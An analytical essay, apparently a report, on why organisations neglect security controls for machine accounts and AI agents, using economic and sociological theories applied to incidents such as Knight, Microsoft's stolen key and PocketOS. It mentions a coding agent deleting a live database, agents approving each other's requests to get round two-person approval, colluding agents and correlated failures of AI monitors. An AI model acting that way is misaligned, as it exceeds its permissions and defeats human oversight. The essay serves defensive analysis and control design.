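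Drift's customers fit this model only in part. They depended on Salesloft's security without Salesloft depending on theirs, and a careless customer posed no obvious danger to the rest. The model also assumes that a firm's own precautions cannot stop threats from elsewhere, but Okta's address limits did stop this one. Dependence on a supplier explains why customers could not make themselves safe by tidying up their own accounts, but not why so many left an effective defence unused, which the work of setting it up explains better.

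### Incentives inside the firm

The engineer who would have to review an account, the manager who sets the engineer's targets and the shareholders who would pay for a breach are different people, and their interests can conflict. The analysis so far has ignored these conflicts by treating the firm as a single decision-maker that weighs costs against losses. Gordon and Loeb list such conflicts among the things their model leaves out.

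In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how to reward an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Raising the reward for a measured task leads the employee to spend more time on it and less on the unmeasured ones. If the neglected work matters enough, the employer does better to weaken the reward or to give the two kinds of work to different people. Amazon's targets for release speed may have taken time away from code review in this way.

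This theory predicts neglect even when the firm would bear the whole loss. It may also explain why telling staff to be careful achieves so little when they have a numerical output target to meet. Microsoft's decision to make security part of every performance review is a direct attempt to rebalance these incentives, but it will work only if reviewers can tell whether an engineer was careful or just lucky.

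Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how such neglect becomes permanent. They draw on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. The process they describe runs as follows:

1. Managers set a target, and output falls short of it.
2. They press staff to produce more, and staff work longer hours.
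3. When there are no more hours to add, staff cut the time they spend on maintenance and improvement.
4. Output rises at once, because equipment and procedures take time to deteriorate.
5. Later they do deteriorate, output falls, and the pressure grows again.

A hypothetical example shows why the shortcut is tempting. A team works 40 hours a week and spends five of them maintaining its tools. If it stops the maintenance, output immediately rises by a seventh. If output per hour then falls by 1% a week, total output stays above its original level for about 13 weeks, then drops below it. A manager who looks at the figures after a month will conclude that the maintenance was a waste of time.

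Neglected security controls can take much longer to cause visible problems than neglected machines. A factory that skips maintenance sees breakdowns within months, and somebody may identify the cause. Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys in 2021 and had no visible trouble from it for about two years. The staff who would have restarted rotation risked causing another outage and had little to gain from success, since nobody would have known which attack they had prevented.

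Individual users face a similar calculation. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because following it takes everyone time every day, while only a few people ever suffer the harm it would prevent.

His argument fits the developers who turned off their coding agents' approval prompts. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each answer takes ten seconds. Over a year of 220 working days, the developer spends about 122 hours answering, which costs roughly $12,000 at $100 an hour. If the prompts prevent a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss, they are worth $1,000, and switching them off is sensible. If the agent can reach a database worth $4 million, preventing a 1% yearly chance of losing it is worth $40,000, and the firm should want the prompts on.

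The developer still bears the nuisance, while most of the loss falls on the firm. The calculation also depends on people reading the two-hundredth prompt of the day as carefully as the first. Prompting only for deletions in live systems would mean two prompts a day, which would cost about $120 a year and would probably get more attention.

### What breaches cost firms

All these calculations depend on how much a firm loses in a breach, and published figures vary widely. Sasha Romanosky's 2016 analysis of about 12,000 cyber incidents, *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, put the typical cost at less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of the firm's yearly revenue. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites IBM's 2024 average of nearly $5 million for a data breach. These figures can both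 be right, because a few very large losses pull an average far above the typical case and the two sources cover different kinds of incident.

The choice of figure settles whether the invented company should review all 90,000 of its machine accounts each year.

| Loss from a breach | Full review ($270,000) pays if it lowers the yearly risk by | Review of the 2,000 most powerful accounts ($6,000) pays if it lowers the yearly risk by |
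|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | More than is possible | 3 percentage points |
| $5 million | 5.4 percentage points | 0.12 percentage points |
| $460 million, as at Knight | 0.06 percentage points | About 0.001 percentage points |

The full review is worth its cost to a company that could suffer a loss like Knight's, but not to one that expects a typical breach. The smaller review is easy to justify in nearly every case, so a firm that has not even checked its most powerful machine accounts is probably falling short of its own standard.

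Even large breaches often do little lasting financial damage. Gordon and colleagues examined Target, Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and found that major breaches often hurt a firm's earnings that year but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as its share price. Their earlier work had found that stock markets were reacting less to breaches than they used to. Investors may have become more tolerant, or firms may have become better at limiting the damage. Either way, shareholders have little reason to demand more spending. Senior executives have a more personal reason to want it, since major breaches often led to changes in senior management, though Knight's chief executive kept his job.

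The case studies also show that firms sharply increase security spending after a major breach. Gordon and colleagues treat this as evidence that the firms had been spending too little even for their own good. That may be right, but the same researchers have helped develop another explanation. A firm that doesn't know where an attack will come can sensibly hold back part of its budget until it finds out. If it believed its risk was 2% and learns from an incident that it is 10%, it should spend more from then on, even if its earlier estimate was reasonable.

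Callegaro and colleagues give another reason to react quickly. Cyberattacks tend to come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new flaw. In their model, each attack temporarily makes another more likely, and defences lose value as technology changes. A firm that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does better than one that fixes its budget in advance. By this reasoning, Cloudflare's costly "Code Red" was not necessarily an overreaction.

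Waiting for more information is hard to justify when an organisation already has the information it needs. Railway changed its API only after the PocketOS incident, although another customer had already reported the same kind of loss. Knight also had an earlier warning, because it had sent false prices to the market in 2011.

### How well the explanations fit the cases

If externalities were the main cause, most of the serious losses would have fallen on outsiders. The cases are divided.

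| Case | Who bore most of the loss | Economic explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight and its shareholders | Managers misjudged the risk |
| Microsoft's signing key | Customers | Externality, and fear of another outage |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Cloudflare | Wrong information about which credentials were in use |
| Drift | Salesloft's customers | Externality, and dependence on a supplier |
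| Amazon's retail outages | Amazon, and probably its independent sellers | Possibly rewards for speed |
| PocketOS | PocketOS and its customers | Missing information at PocketOS; externality at Railway |
| AI developers' tests | Outside organisations, and also OpenAI | Partly externality |

Knight is the hardest case for the externality argument to explain, because the firm itself stood to lose almost everything and a second technician would have cost little. Its behaviour is even stranger than the Gordon-Loeb model suggests, because Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and note that a firm that fears ruin should spend more than their formula gives. The remaining economic explanation is that Knight's managers thought a runaway router too unlikely to justify any precaution. They never considered how the router could fail in their reviews, so the reviews gave them no reason to think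 otherwise.

In the PocketOS case, the economic explanation can depend on whose decision one examines. Crane risked his own business when he stored the token, so an externality cannot explain that choice, but he says he did not know what the token allowed. Railway decided how long to wait before destroying a volume, and its customers would suffer most if the wait was too short. But the customers who needed a delay did not yet know they needed it, and those whose scripts relied on immediate deletion would have complained about it at once.

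OpenAI's monitoring fits the externality argument quite well, since it detected the threat to OpenAI and not the harm to Hugging Face. A company that sets up monitoring to protect its own property will tend to find threats to itself first. But OpenAI also had to pause part of its training, so better monitoring would have served OpenAI's own interests too.

A similar doubt applies to Microsoft, the strongest case for externalities. Customers had their mail stolen, but Microsoft then committed the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security work. Even if only a small part of that effort was due to the stolen key and the test account, it probably cost Microsoft far more than resuming key rotation in 2021 would have. If its managers had foreseen the reaction, self-interest might have been enough to make them act. The externality matters less here than their failure to predict how much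 of the loss Microsoft would bear.

Economic models can make almost any decision look rational if one can choose the manager's estimate of the risk afterwards, and none of the cases includes a record of what managers believed about the probability of an accident. The models are more credible where they predict a pattern. Cost and fixed cost predict that firms will apply controls to new accounts sooner than to old ones, and Datadog's figures on pipelines and ageing keys are consistent with that. Anderson's argument predicts that protection will improve once the party in control has to answer for the loss. Salesforce's compulsory limits fit that prediction less well, because Salesforce put the burden on its suppliers only after two rounds of thefts had embarrassed it as well.

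Some of the failures would have taken so little effort to avoid that prices and incentives hardly seem to matter. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using a message board in May could have taken a few minutes to tell the incident responders. Somebody at Knight could have opened one of 97 e-mails.

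## What the sociology of organisations explains

When acting would take almost no money or effort, a comparison of costs and benefits can't easily explain why nobody acts. Sociologists and social psychologists look instead at which tasks people regard as their own, and at what each person can see from their place in the organisation.

### When several people could act

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person or team to do less when others could act too. The classic evidence comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), which reports an experiment at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom with what were actually recorded voices. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. The student could not tell what any other listener was doing, but could get help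 from an assistant in the corridor. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

| Other listeners | Students tested | Reported before the victim's voice stopped | Average time | Chance that at least one listener would have reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 85% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

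The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is the chance that one listener reports and *n* is the number of listeners. Each student was much less likely to act in a larger group, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end hardly changed. The larger group was slower, however. By forty-five seconds into the seizure, a lone listener would have helped about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have helped.

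The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. When others were listening, each student bore less of the duty to help and less of any later blame, and could assume someone else was already helping.

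A later paper, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), combined results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others modestly reduced helping, by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise sooner, and when the bystanders were not strangers.

Footage of real conflicts is even more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and each additional bystander made help more likely. Most bystanders still did nothing; on average, about 16 people were present and fewer than four intervened.

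A company's unreviewed accounts probably have more in common with the 1968 experiment than with a street fight. Everyone in the street can see the fight and whether anyone has stepped in. But a service account that nobody has reviewed looks the same as one reviewed yesterday, and each team may not see what the others have done. The OpenAI staff who noticed agents using a message board in May could easily have assumed that the security team knew, though nobody has reported what they thought.

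### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled the bystanders' problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Any one of *N* players can pay a cost *c* to give every player, including themselves, a benefit *b*. One volunteer is enough, and if nobody volunteers, nobody gets the benefit.

Suppose that all the players are alike and each holds back with probability *q*. A player who volunteers gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who holds back gets *b* unless the other *N* − 1 players all hold back too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N* − 1). The situation is stable when neither choice is better than the other, so that the cost of volunteering equals the expected loss from waiting:

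*c* = *b* × *q*^(*N* − 1)

Solving for *q* gives (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). The chance that all *N* players hold back is *q*^*N*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). The table shows the result for teams that could each fix a problem at a tenth of what the fix is worth to them.

| Teams that could act | Chance that a given team acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
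| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

In this game, a team on its own always acts, because the fix is worth more than it costs. Each additional team raises the probability that the problem stays unfixed, up to a limit of 10%. The players are selfish and calculate perfectly, so diffusion of responsibility can result from rational self-interest as well as from psychology.

In experiments, people volunteer more than the formula predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, which contradicts the theory. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested groups of up to about 100 people. When volunteering cost half of the benefit, 21% of the people in the largest group volunteered, although the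 formula predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none.

The study closest to ordinary work, *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025), found no effect of team size on volunteering. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people online to rate internet comments for hate speech, then asked for one volunteer per team to do a second round. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers who expected others to volunteer were more willing to do so themselves. Team size mattered only when the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no use beyond the payment.

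This finding is a problem for the explanation that accounts go unreviewed because so many teams could review them. But the participants in these experiments all received an explicit request and knew that one volunteer would be enough, whereas a company's teams get no message asking for someone to review an account such as "svc-report-02".

The review may also cost the team that does it more than it saves that team. If it takes $600 of the team's time, cuts the team's expected losses by $200 and saves the whole company $5,000, the team has no reason to volunteer, whether or not another team could do it. The review then happens only if somebody with authority over the team assigns it.

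### Many hands and extra guards

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the result. He argued that individual officials can still answer for what they contributed, which requires someone to trace the contributions.

AI agents make it harder to trace responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability weakens as it is spread across teams and levels of hierarchy, and across the companies that provide an AI system, those that deploy it and the people who use it. Agents that start other agents lengthen the chain further. In the PocketOS deletion, the founder, the maker of the coding tool and the hosting company could each have prevented the loss, and each could blame the other two.

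Adding more people to a check can weaken it. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned of this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which discussed proposals made after the September 2001 attacks to put more guards at US nuclear sites. A new guard might be working for the terrorists. Guards might also pay less attention because they rely on one another, and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

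Sagan illustrated the loss of attention with invented numbers. Bunn's reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), shows how much the result depends on those numbers. A single guard stops an attack 75% of the time. In Sagan's version, each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered it by 15% or 5% of its current value for each additional guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

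| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points per extra guard | Bunn: minus 15% per extra guard | Bunn: minus 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn points out that no public data show which column is closest to the truth. He also gives a reason why guards might become more effective in numbers. Some guards at US power plants said they would run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. The second guard helps in every column, which is reassuring for two-person approval, and the dispute is about the third and later guards.

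Experiments on double-checking also support using a second person, but the benefit is smaller than it would be if the two worked independently. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, two working independently should find 91%. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, alone or in pairs. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors had, though the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Cymek also describes an earlier study in which two people monitoring an automated chemical plant checked no more decisions between them than one person did.

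A colleague who approves a software change is in the same position as Cymek's second inspector, because the author has already said the change is ready. The approval is useful, but a company that counts it as a fully independent check will overestimate its protection.

### How an anomaly becomes normal

Diffusion of responsibility explains why people leave a problem to others, but not why people who have looked at a problem decide it is acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan addressed the second question in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the US space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

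The space shuttle Challenger was lost because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. From 1981, engineers found that hot gas was causing damage to these seals that the design did not allow for. Each time, they analysed the damage and concluded that a margin of safety remained, and the shuttle flew again. They took each safe return as evidence that damaged seals were tolerable, and widened their idea of normal damage to fit what they had seen. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the engineers had largely followed NASA's procedures for accepting risks, and that the departure from the original design looked like deviance only to outsiders afterwards.

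Vaughan's second idea is structural secrecy. Specialised departments, long chains of command and standard paperwork can keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding it.

OpenAI's tests are a good example of structural secrecy. The leaders who let the tests resume in July did not know about the message board that other staff had seen in May and June, and their decision was reasonable given what they knew. An economic model would wrongly treat OpenAI as a single decision-maker that knew about the messages and chose to carry on.

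There is less evidence of normalisation at OpenAI. The June responders looked at the problem and advised that the run could continue, but that is one decision with no published reasons, whereas Vaughan had years of engineering records and interviews. The UK AI Security Institute's case is closer to the pattern Vaughan described. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, nothing had gone wrong, and it kept allowing it as the models became more capable.

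### Drift towards the edge

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a slower process in which nobody has to judge anything acceptable. He pictured daily work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes broke, beyond the second staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third there are accidents. Managers push work away from the first boundary and staff push it away from the second. Both pressures tend to move it towards the third, the only one people cannot feel as they approach.

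Several layers of defence make the drift harder to notice. Removing one layer has no visible effect while the others still hold, so each can weaken separately. One more ordinary action can then cause an accident, and the people whose earlier decisions made it possible may have worked in different departments, years apart.

Microsoft's stolen signing key fits this description closely. Microsoft paused key rotation after an outage, and it combined its key lists at customers' request without adequately updating the software that checked tokens. Each change relieved an immediate pressure, but together they let attackers use a key from 2016 to open government mailboxes in 2023.

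Drift is a safer label for that case than normalisation of deviance, because it doesn't depend on what the engineers believed, which the review board did not report. It is also close to an economic explanation, since Rasmussen describes pressures to economise, and Repenning and Sterman's account of neglected maintenance describes similar behaviour. Rasmussen adds that several sensible savings can combine into a danger that nobody chose. The weakness of his account is that anyone who knows the outcome can describe the events before it as a drift towards it.

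### Controls for outsiders to see

Some controls exist mainly because outsiders expect them. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt the structures their society regards as proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. When the official structure fits the work badly, the organisation lets the two diverge, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers then avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and trust that everyone is acting in good faith. Boxenbaum's later review of this research, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, treats decoupling as one of the theory's central claims, along with the claim that organisations come to resemble one another.

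The accounting scholar Michael Power extended the point to auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). Inspecting the work itself is expensive, so auditors increasingly inspect the organisation's own system for checking it. The organisation learns to produce records that an auditor can examine, and good records reassure everyone. The signed review of "svc-report-02", with "keep" on every line, is a small example.

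Knight's annual certificate shows the same thing on a larger scale, since nine senior people signed statements in good faith, relying on a list of controls. Meyer and Rowan's theory fits this case well because it doesn't require anyone to be cynical.

Decoupling also fits the Knight case less well because it usually protects daily work from a rule that would get in the way, and nothing in the regulator's findings suggests that anybody at Knight wanted to shield the order router from a limit on its trading. The compliance staff may have misunderstood what an evaluation was. A third of the organisations surveyed by Enterprise Management Associates said they require every agent to have its own identity but enforce this inconsistently, which is a clearer case of a gap between rule and practice. The survey cannot show why the gap exists, and some of those organisations may have been partway through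 introducing the rule.

### Blame for the nearest person

What an organisation learns from an accident depends on where it puts the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the common mistake of blaming a human operator who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

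Amazon's description of the Cost Explorer interruption as "user error" follows this pattern. But the engineers had reportedly chosen to let the agent work without intervention, so they had more control than Elish's operators. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review, so its public explanation did not stop it from changing the system.

Blame can also move away from the operator. *No One to Blame* lists the AI system, end users and other organisations among the targets. PocketOS's founder published the agent's apparent confession and mainly blamed his suppliers. A company that accepts such a confession as the explanation may change its model or its prompt but leave the powerful token in the file.

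### The trouble with learning from accidents

All these accounts draw on studies of organisations where something went wrong, which makes them hard to test. As with IBM's breach figures, a failing explains little if it is just as common among organisations that had no accident. Vaughan's detailed book on how NASA came to accept damaged seals cannot show how often organisations accept an anomaly and turn out to be right.

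Hindsight is a second problem. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a little-known nineteenth-century war to people and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group rated the ending it had heard as more likely than did people who had heard none, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. An investigator who reads Knight's 97 e-mails already knows which system failed, so the e-mails may look more significant than they did to the staff who received them among other messages that morning. Nobody has published how many of those other messages described errors that came to nothing.

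If a team receives 1,000 alerts a year and two are serious, someone who dismisses every alert is right 99.8% of the time, and the habit looks like negligence only when an investigator singles out the two serious alerts.

Rasmussen also points out that nobody follows rules to the letter in practice, so an investigator who starts from the rulebook can find a violation after any accident. John Allspaw raised the same objection about Knight, and it applies just as much to sociologists. "Normalisation", "drift" and "decoupling" are names for departures from a standard, and the person choosing the standard usually knows the outcome.

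The hindsight objection is weaker where somebody recorded a concern beforehand. Microsoft had set a date for retiring its key, and a Railway customer had reported losing live data through the API eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. These problems were already known, although it takes hindsight to know that they were the ones that mattered.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied organisations that do dangerous work and rarely have accidents: US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. They found that divided work and production pressure did not have to lead to neglect. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop the landings. In one often-repeated story, a sailor lost a tool on the flight deck and reported it. The officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool,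 and praised the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who may stop a run, like those the sailors already had. The State Department's security staff similarly followed up an alert that had produced false alarms before.

However, this research has the opposite selection problem. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and nobody compared them with organisations that had the same habits but may have had accidents. Carriers also have large budgets and constant training, and a fire would endanger the crew themselves. The crew's care is therefore as much an example of self-protection as of a healthy culture.

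### Where sociology and economics disagree

The two approaches often predict the same behaviour, so finding neglect in a shared task does not show which explanation is right. Diekmann's selfish players leave work to each other just as the students did. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model that responds to Sagan, shows that having more people watch a system can make it less reliable simply because each of them free-rides.

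The economic and sociological explanations predict neglect in different situations, depending on who owns the control and who bears the loss. In the simplest economic account, a firm neglects a control when others would suffer most from its failure, even if one team clearly owns it. Diffusion of responsibility and structural secrecy predict neglect when no single person or team owns the control or has all the relevant information, even if the firm itself would bear the loss.

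| | The organisation bore most of the loss | Others bore much or most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One party clearly owned the control | Neither predicts neglect: Cloudflare in 2023, PocketOS's token | Economics predicts neglect: Railway's immediate deletions |
| Ownership or knowledge was divided | Sociology predicts neglect: Knight | Both predict neglect: the Drift tokens, OpenAI's tests |

Knight best supports the sociological explanation. The firm had strong reasons to protect itself, but nobody appears to have had the job of asking how the router could fail. Railway best supports the economic explanation, because it alone decided how its API deleted data, while its customers bore the risk. The two failures in the top left of the table look like factual mistakes. PocketOS's founder did not know what the token could do, and Cloudflare missed four credentials out of thousands, which is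 much closer to a slip than to neglect. Cloudflare's place in the table is a guess, because it has not said who decided to skip those four.

Economists can also explain Knight by the incentives of the people inside the firm, so the case does not clearly belong to sociology. The firm's one known automatic stop on losses covered certain strategies of a single trading group. That group may have maintained its limits because it saw them as its own, or because its pay depended on the results. The regulator's order is consistent with both explanations.

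OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute make a better comparison. Outsiders bore the immediate harm in both cases, but the institute stopped its runs far sooner after an alert. Who bore the harm therefore cannot explain the difference, but how each organisation passed on the warning might. The institute might also have stopped sooner because it had no product to release and its warning was clearer.

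An experiment would be stronger evidence than any pair of cases, and Meta has run one that comes close to what is needed. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) noticed that Meta's engineers often asked a whole team to review a change, and suspected that each member was leaving it to the others. For a random half of 12,500 engineers, the software also named one suitable person from its top three suggestions. Changes then spent 11.6% less time in review. Reviewers looked at each change for about as long as before, and changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down.

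The trial left pay and the potential harm from a bad change the same, so it is good evidence that ownership matters separately from who bears the loss. Its support for a sociological explanation is less clear, because a named reviewer is also easier to blame for a delay. Another limitation is that the trial measured speed, and an 11.6% improvement is far smaller than the gap between a reviewed account and one that nobody has looked at for years.

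To distinguish the explanations more fully, a company could randomly divide 4,000 of its own unreviewed machine accounts into four groups.

| | No charge for a late review | The team's budget pays for each late review |
|---|---|---|
| The request goes to a team | 1,000 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
| The request goes to a named member of the team | 1,000 accounts | 1,000 accounts |

If diffusion of responsibility is the main problem, naming a person should raise the number of completed reviews even without a charge. If the main problem is that teams don't bear the consequences of neglect, the charge should raise that number even when the request goes to a shared mailbox. The company would have to keep individual results from managers so that being named did not become a threat. It would also have to count the permissions reviewers removed, because people can finish a review on time by choosing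 "keep" on every line.

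## Which controls carry over to machines, and what makes organisations apply them

Completing more reviews helps only if the reviews do some good. Companies have long reviewed employees' access, and the results are poor enough to raise doubts about applying the same procedure to machines.

### How well access reviews work for employees

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive. The average answer was 22.8%, but in a real case they cite, reviewers removed only 1.2%. Kern's doctoral dissertation (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, a review at a large telecommunications company, but reports that 93.9% of 71,464 decisions were "keep", so reviewers removed about 6%. Neither account explains the difference. Both figures are far below the specialists'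 estimate, although this company may have had fewer excessive permissions than most.

The experts thought more than three-quarters of permissions were justified, so a high share of "keep" decisions doesn't prove carelessness. Kern has more direct evidence of mistakes. The researchers trained a model on each reviewer's decisions, used the models to predict what other reviewers should have decided, and flagged approvals that contradicted the predictions. In part of the data they flagged 33 approvals, and the company's experts confirmed that 30 were errors. The method picks out the most suspicious decisions, so this result doesn't give the overall error rate.

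Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, tried to make access reviews easier. They interviewed practitioners and identified scale, technical complexity, frequent reviews, human error and exceptional cases as the main difficulties. They concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the user, the user's job and the history of the access policy, and designed an interface called AuthzMap based on this. In a test with 340 participants, AuthzMap was more efficient than two commercial systems in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one task and reduced it in another.

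Baumer and colleagues also found it easier to save time than to improve decisions. They gave 102 students a one-page description of an invented marketing department and asked each to review 160 permissions, half of them excessive. For two of the three groups, the software preselected an answer for every permission, which the student could change.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Share of permissions kept (50% was correct) | Excessive share of those kept |
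|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

Preselecting "remove" led students to remove more permissions, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Students with no preselected answer caught about three-quarters of the excessive permissions, so people can do this work reasonably well when they know what each job involves and nobody will complain about a mistake. Managers often have neither advantage. One of the experts recalled a company that required a written note for each permission, where a reviewer typed question marks in every box. SecurityWeek's *Your Line of Business Hates Access Certifications* compares the task to checking ticket stubs in a cinema during the film.

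A reviewer of machine accounts usually knows even less, and some existing tools could mislead them. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* describes a tool that can recommend removing access from users who have not signed in for 30 days or whose access differs from their colleagues'. The reviewer can accept all the recommendations at once. If these tests were applied unchanged to machine accounts, the first would flag a program that runs only at the end of each quarter, and the second would make little sense for a program that does a unique job.

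### What is different about agents

AI agents raise problems that service accounts running fixed programs do not, and several papers described them in 2026.

Two-person approval works because nobody can approve their own request. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, repeats an industry warning that agents can get round this by approving each other's requests. If both agents run on the same model, the second may also miss the same problems as the first. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) notes that language models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

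A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two approvers misses a harmful request with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two approvers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second approver adds nothing. People's errors are correlated too, as Cymek's inspectors showed, so agents differ from people only in degree in this respect. A company can lower the correlation by using a different model, a person or a fixed rule as the approver.

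*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) shows formally that oversight by two agents can protect against one rogue agent, while protection against *k* colluding agents takes *k* + 1 overseers. Choosing *k* is hard when the agents are copies of one model, because a document that misleads one copy may mislead them all.

A second difficulty is that individually harmless permissions can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and send e-mail outside the company. A reviewer might reasonably approve each permission, yet together the agents could send customer records to a stranger. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access.

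Companies already check whether one employee has a dangerous combination of permissions, such as Dana's ability to create suppliers and pay them. Kern describes a financial company with about 4,500 employees that had 32 rules against combining certain kinds of duty. These became 12,295 forbidden pairs when written out for individual roles and permissions. But such rules miss a combination split between two agents. Two employees could also pool their access, but they would normally have to agree to break the rules, while agents may pass data to each other as part of their ordinary work.

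Parisel proposes to find such combinations by mapping which agents can influence one another. Two agents are linked if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages, provided that their permissions cover resources far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2*D* + 1), where *D* is the level of the smallest unit that contains both. This gives 1/2 if that unit is the whole company (*D* = 0), 1/8 if it is a department (*D* = 1) and 1/32 if it is a team (*D* = 2). Parisel then multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 and 2, depending on how sensitive the resources are. With a threshold of 0.3, the map would show links that span departments and leave out those within one.

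The map shows what could happen, not what agents have done, and Parisel demonstrates it on an illustrative company, so it is unclear how many false alarms it would raise in practice. Still, some automated method seems necessary, because even 100 agents form 4,950 pairs.

The third problem is speed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that demands on human overseers can grow faster than people can intervene. If 50 agents each take 200 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each action, checking them all takes about 21 full-time staff. Reviewing agents every six months doesn't solve this, because some exist only for an afternoon.

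The problem is less serious where software can check the work. Reid and colleagues note that programs can test code quickly, while legal work needs a qualified person's judgement. A company could also limit human checks to the 1% of actions that could do serious damage, which would take one person less than two hours a day.

### Which controls still work

Four controls carry over almost unchanged, because they do not depend on whether a person, a script or an agent uses the account:

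- a named owner for each account
- an expiry date for its access
- credentials that work only for particular systems and operations
- separation between test and live systems

An access token without permission to delete a database prevents accidental deletion equally well whether an employee or an AI agent is using the token. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats enforcing such limits outside the model as a distinct compliance problem for agents.

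Deciding where the limits should be is harder, since nobody can list everything an agent will need. Salomon and colleagues suggest giving coding agents read-only access to live databases by default. An agent that needs to make a change would get temporary extra access, and would need separate authorisation before altering the database's structure.

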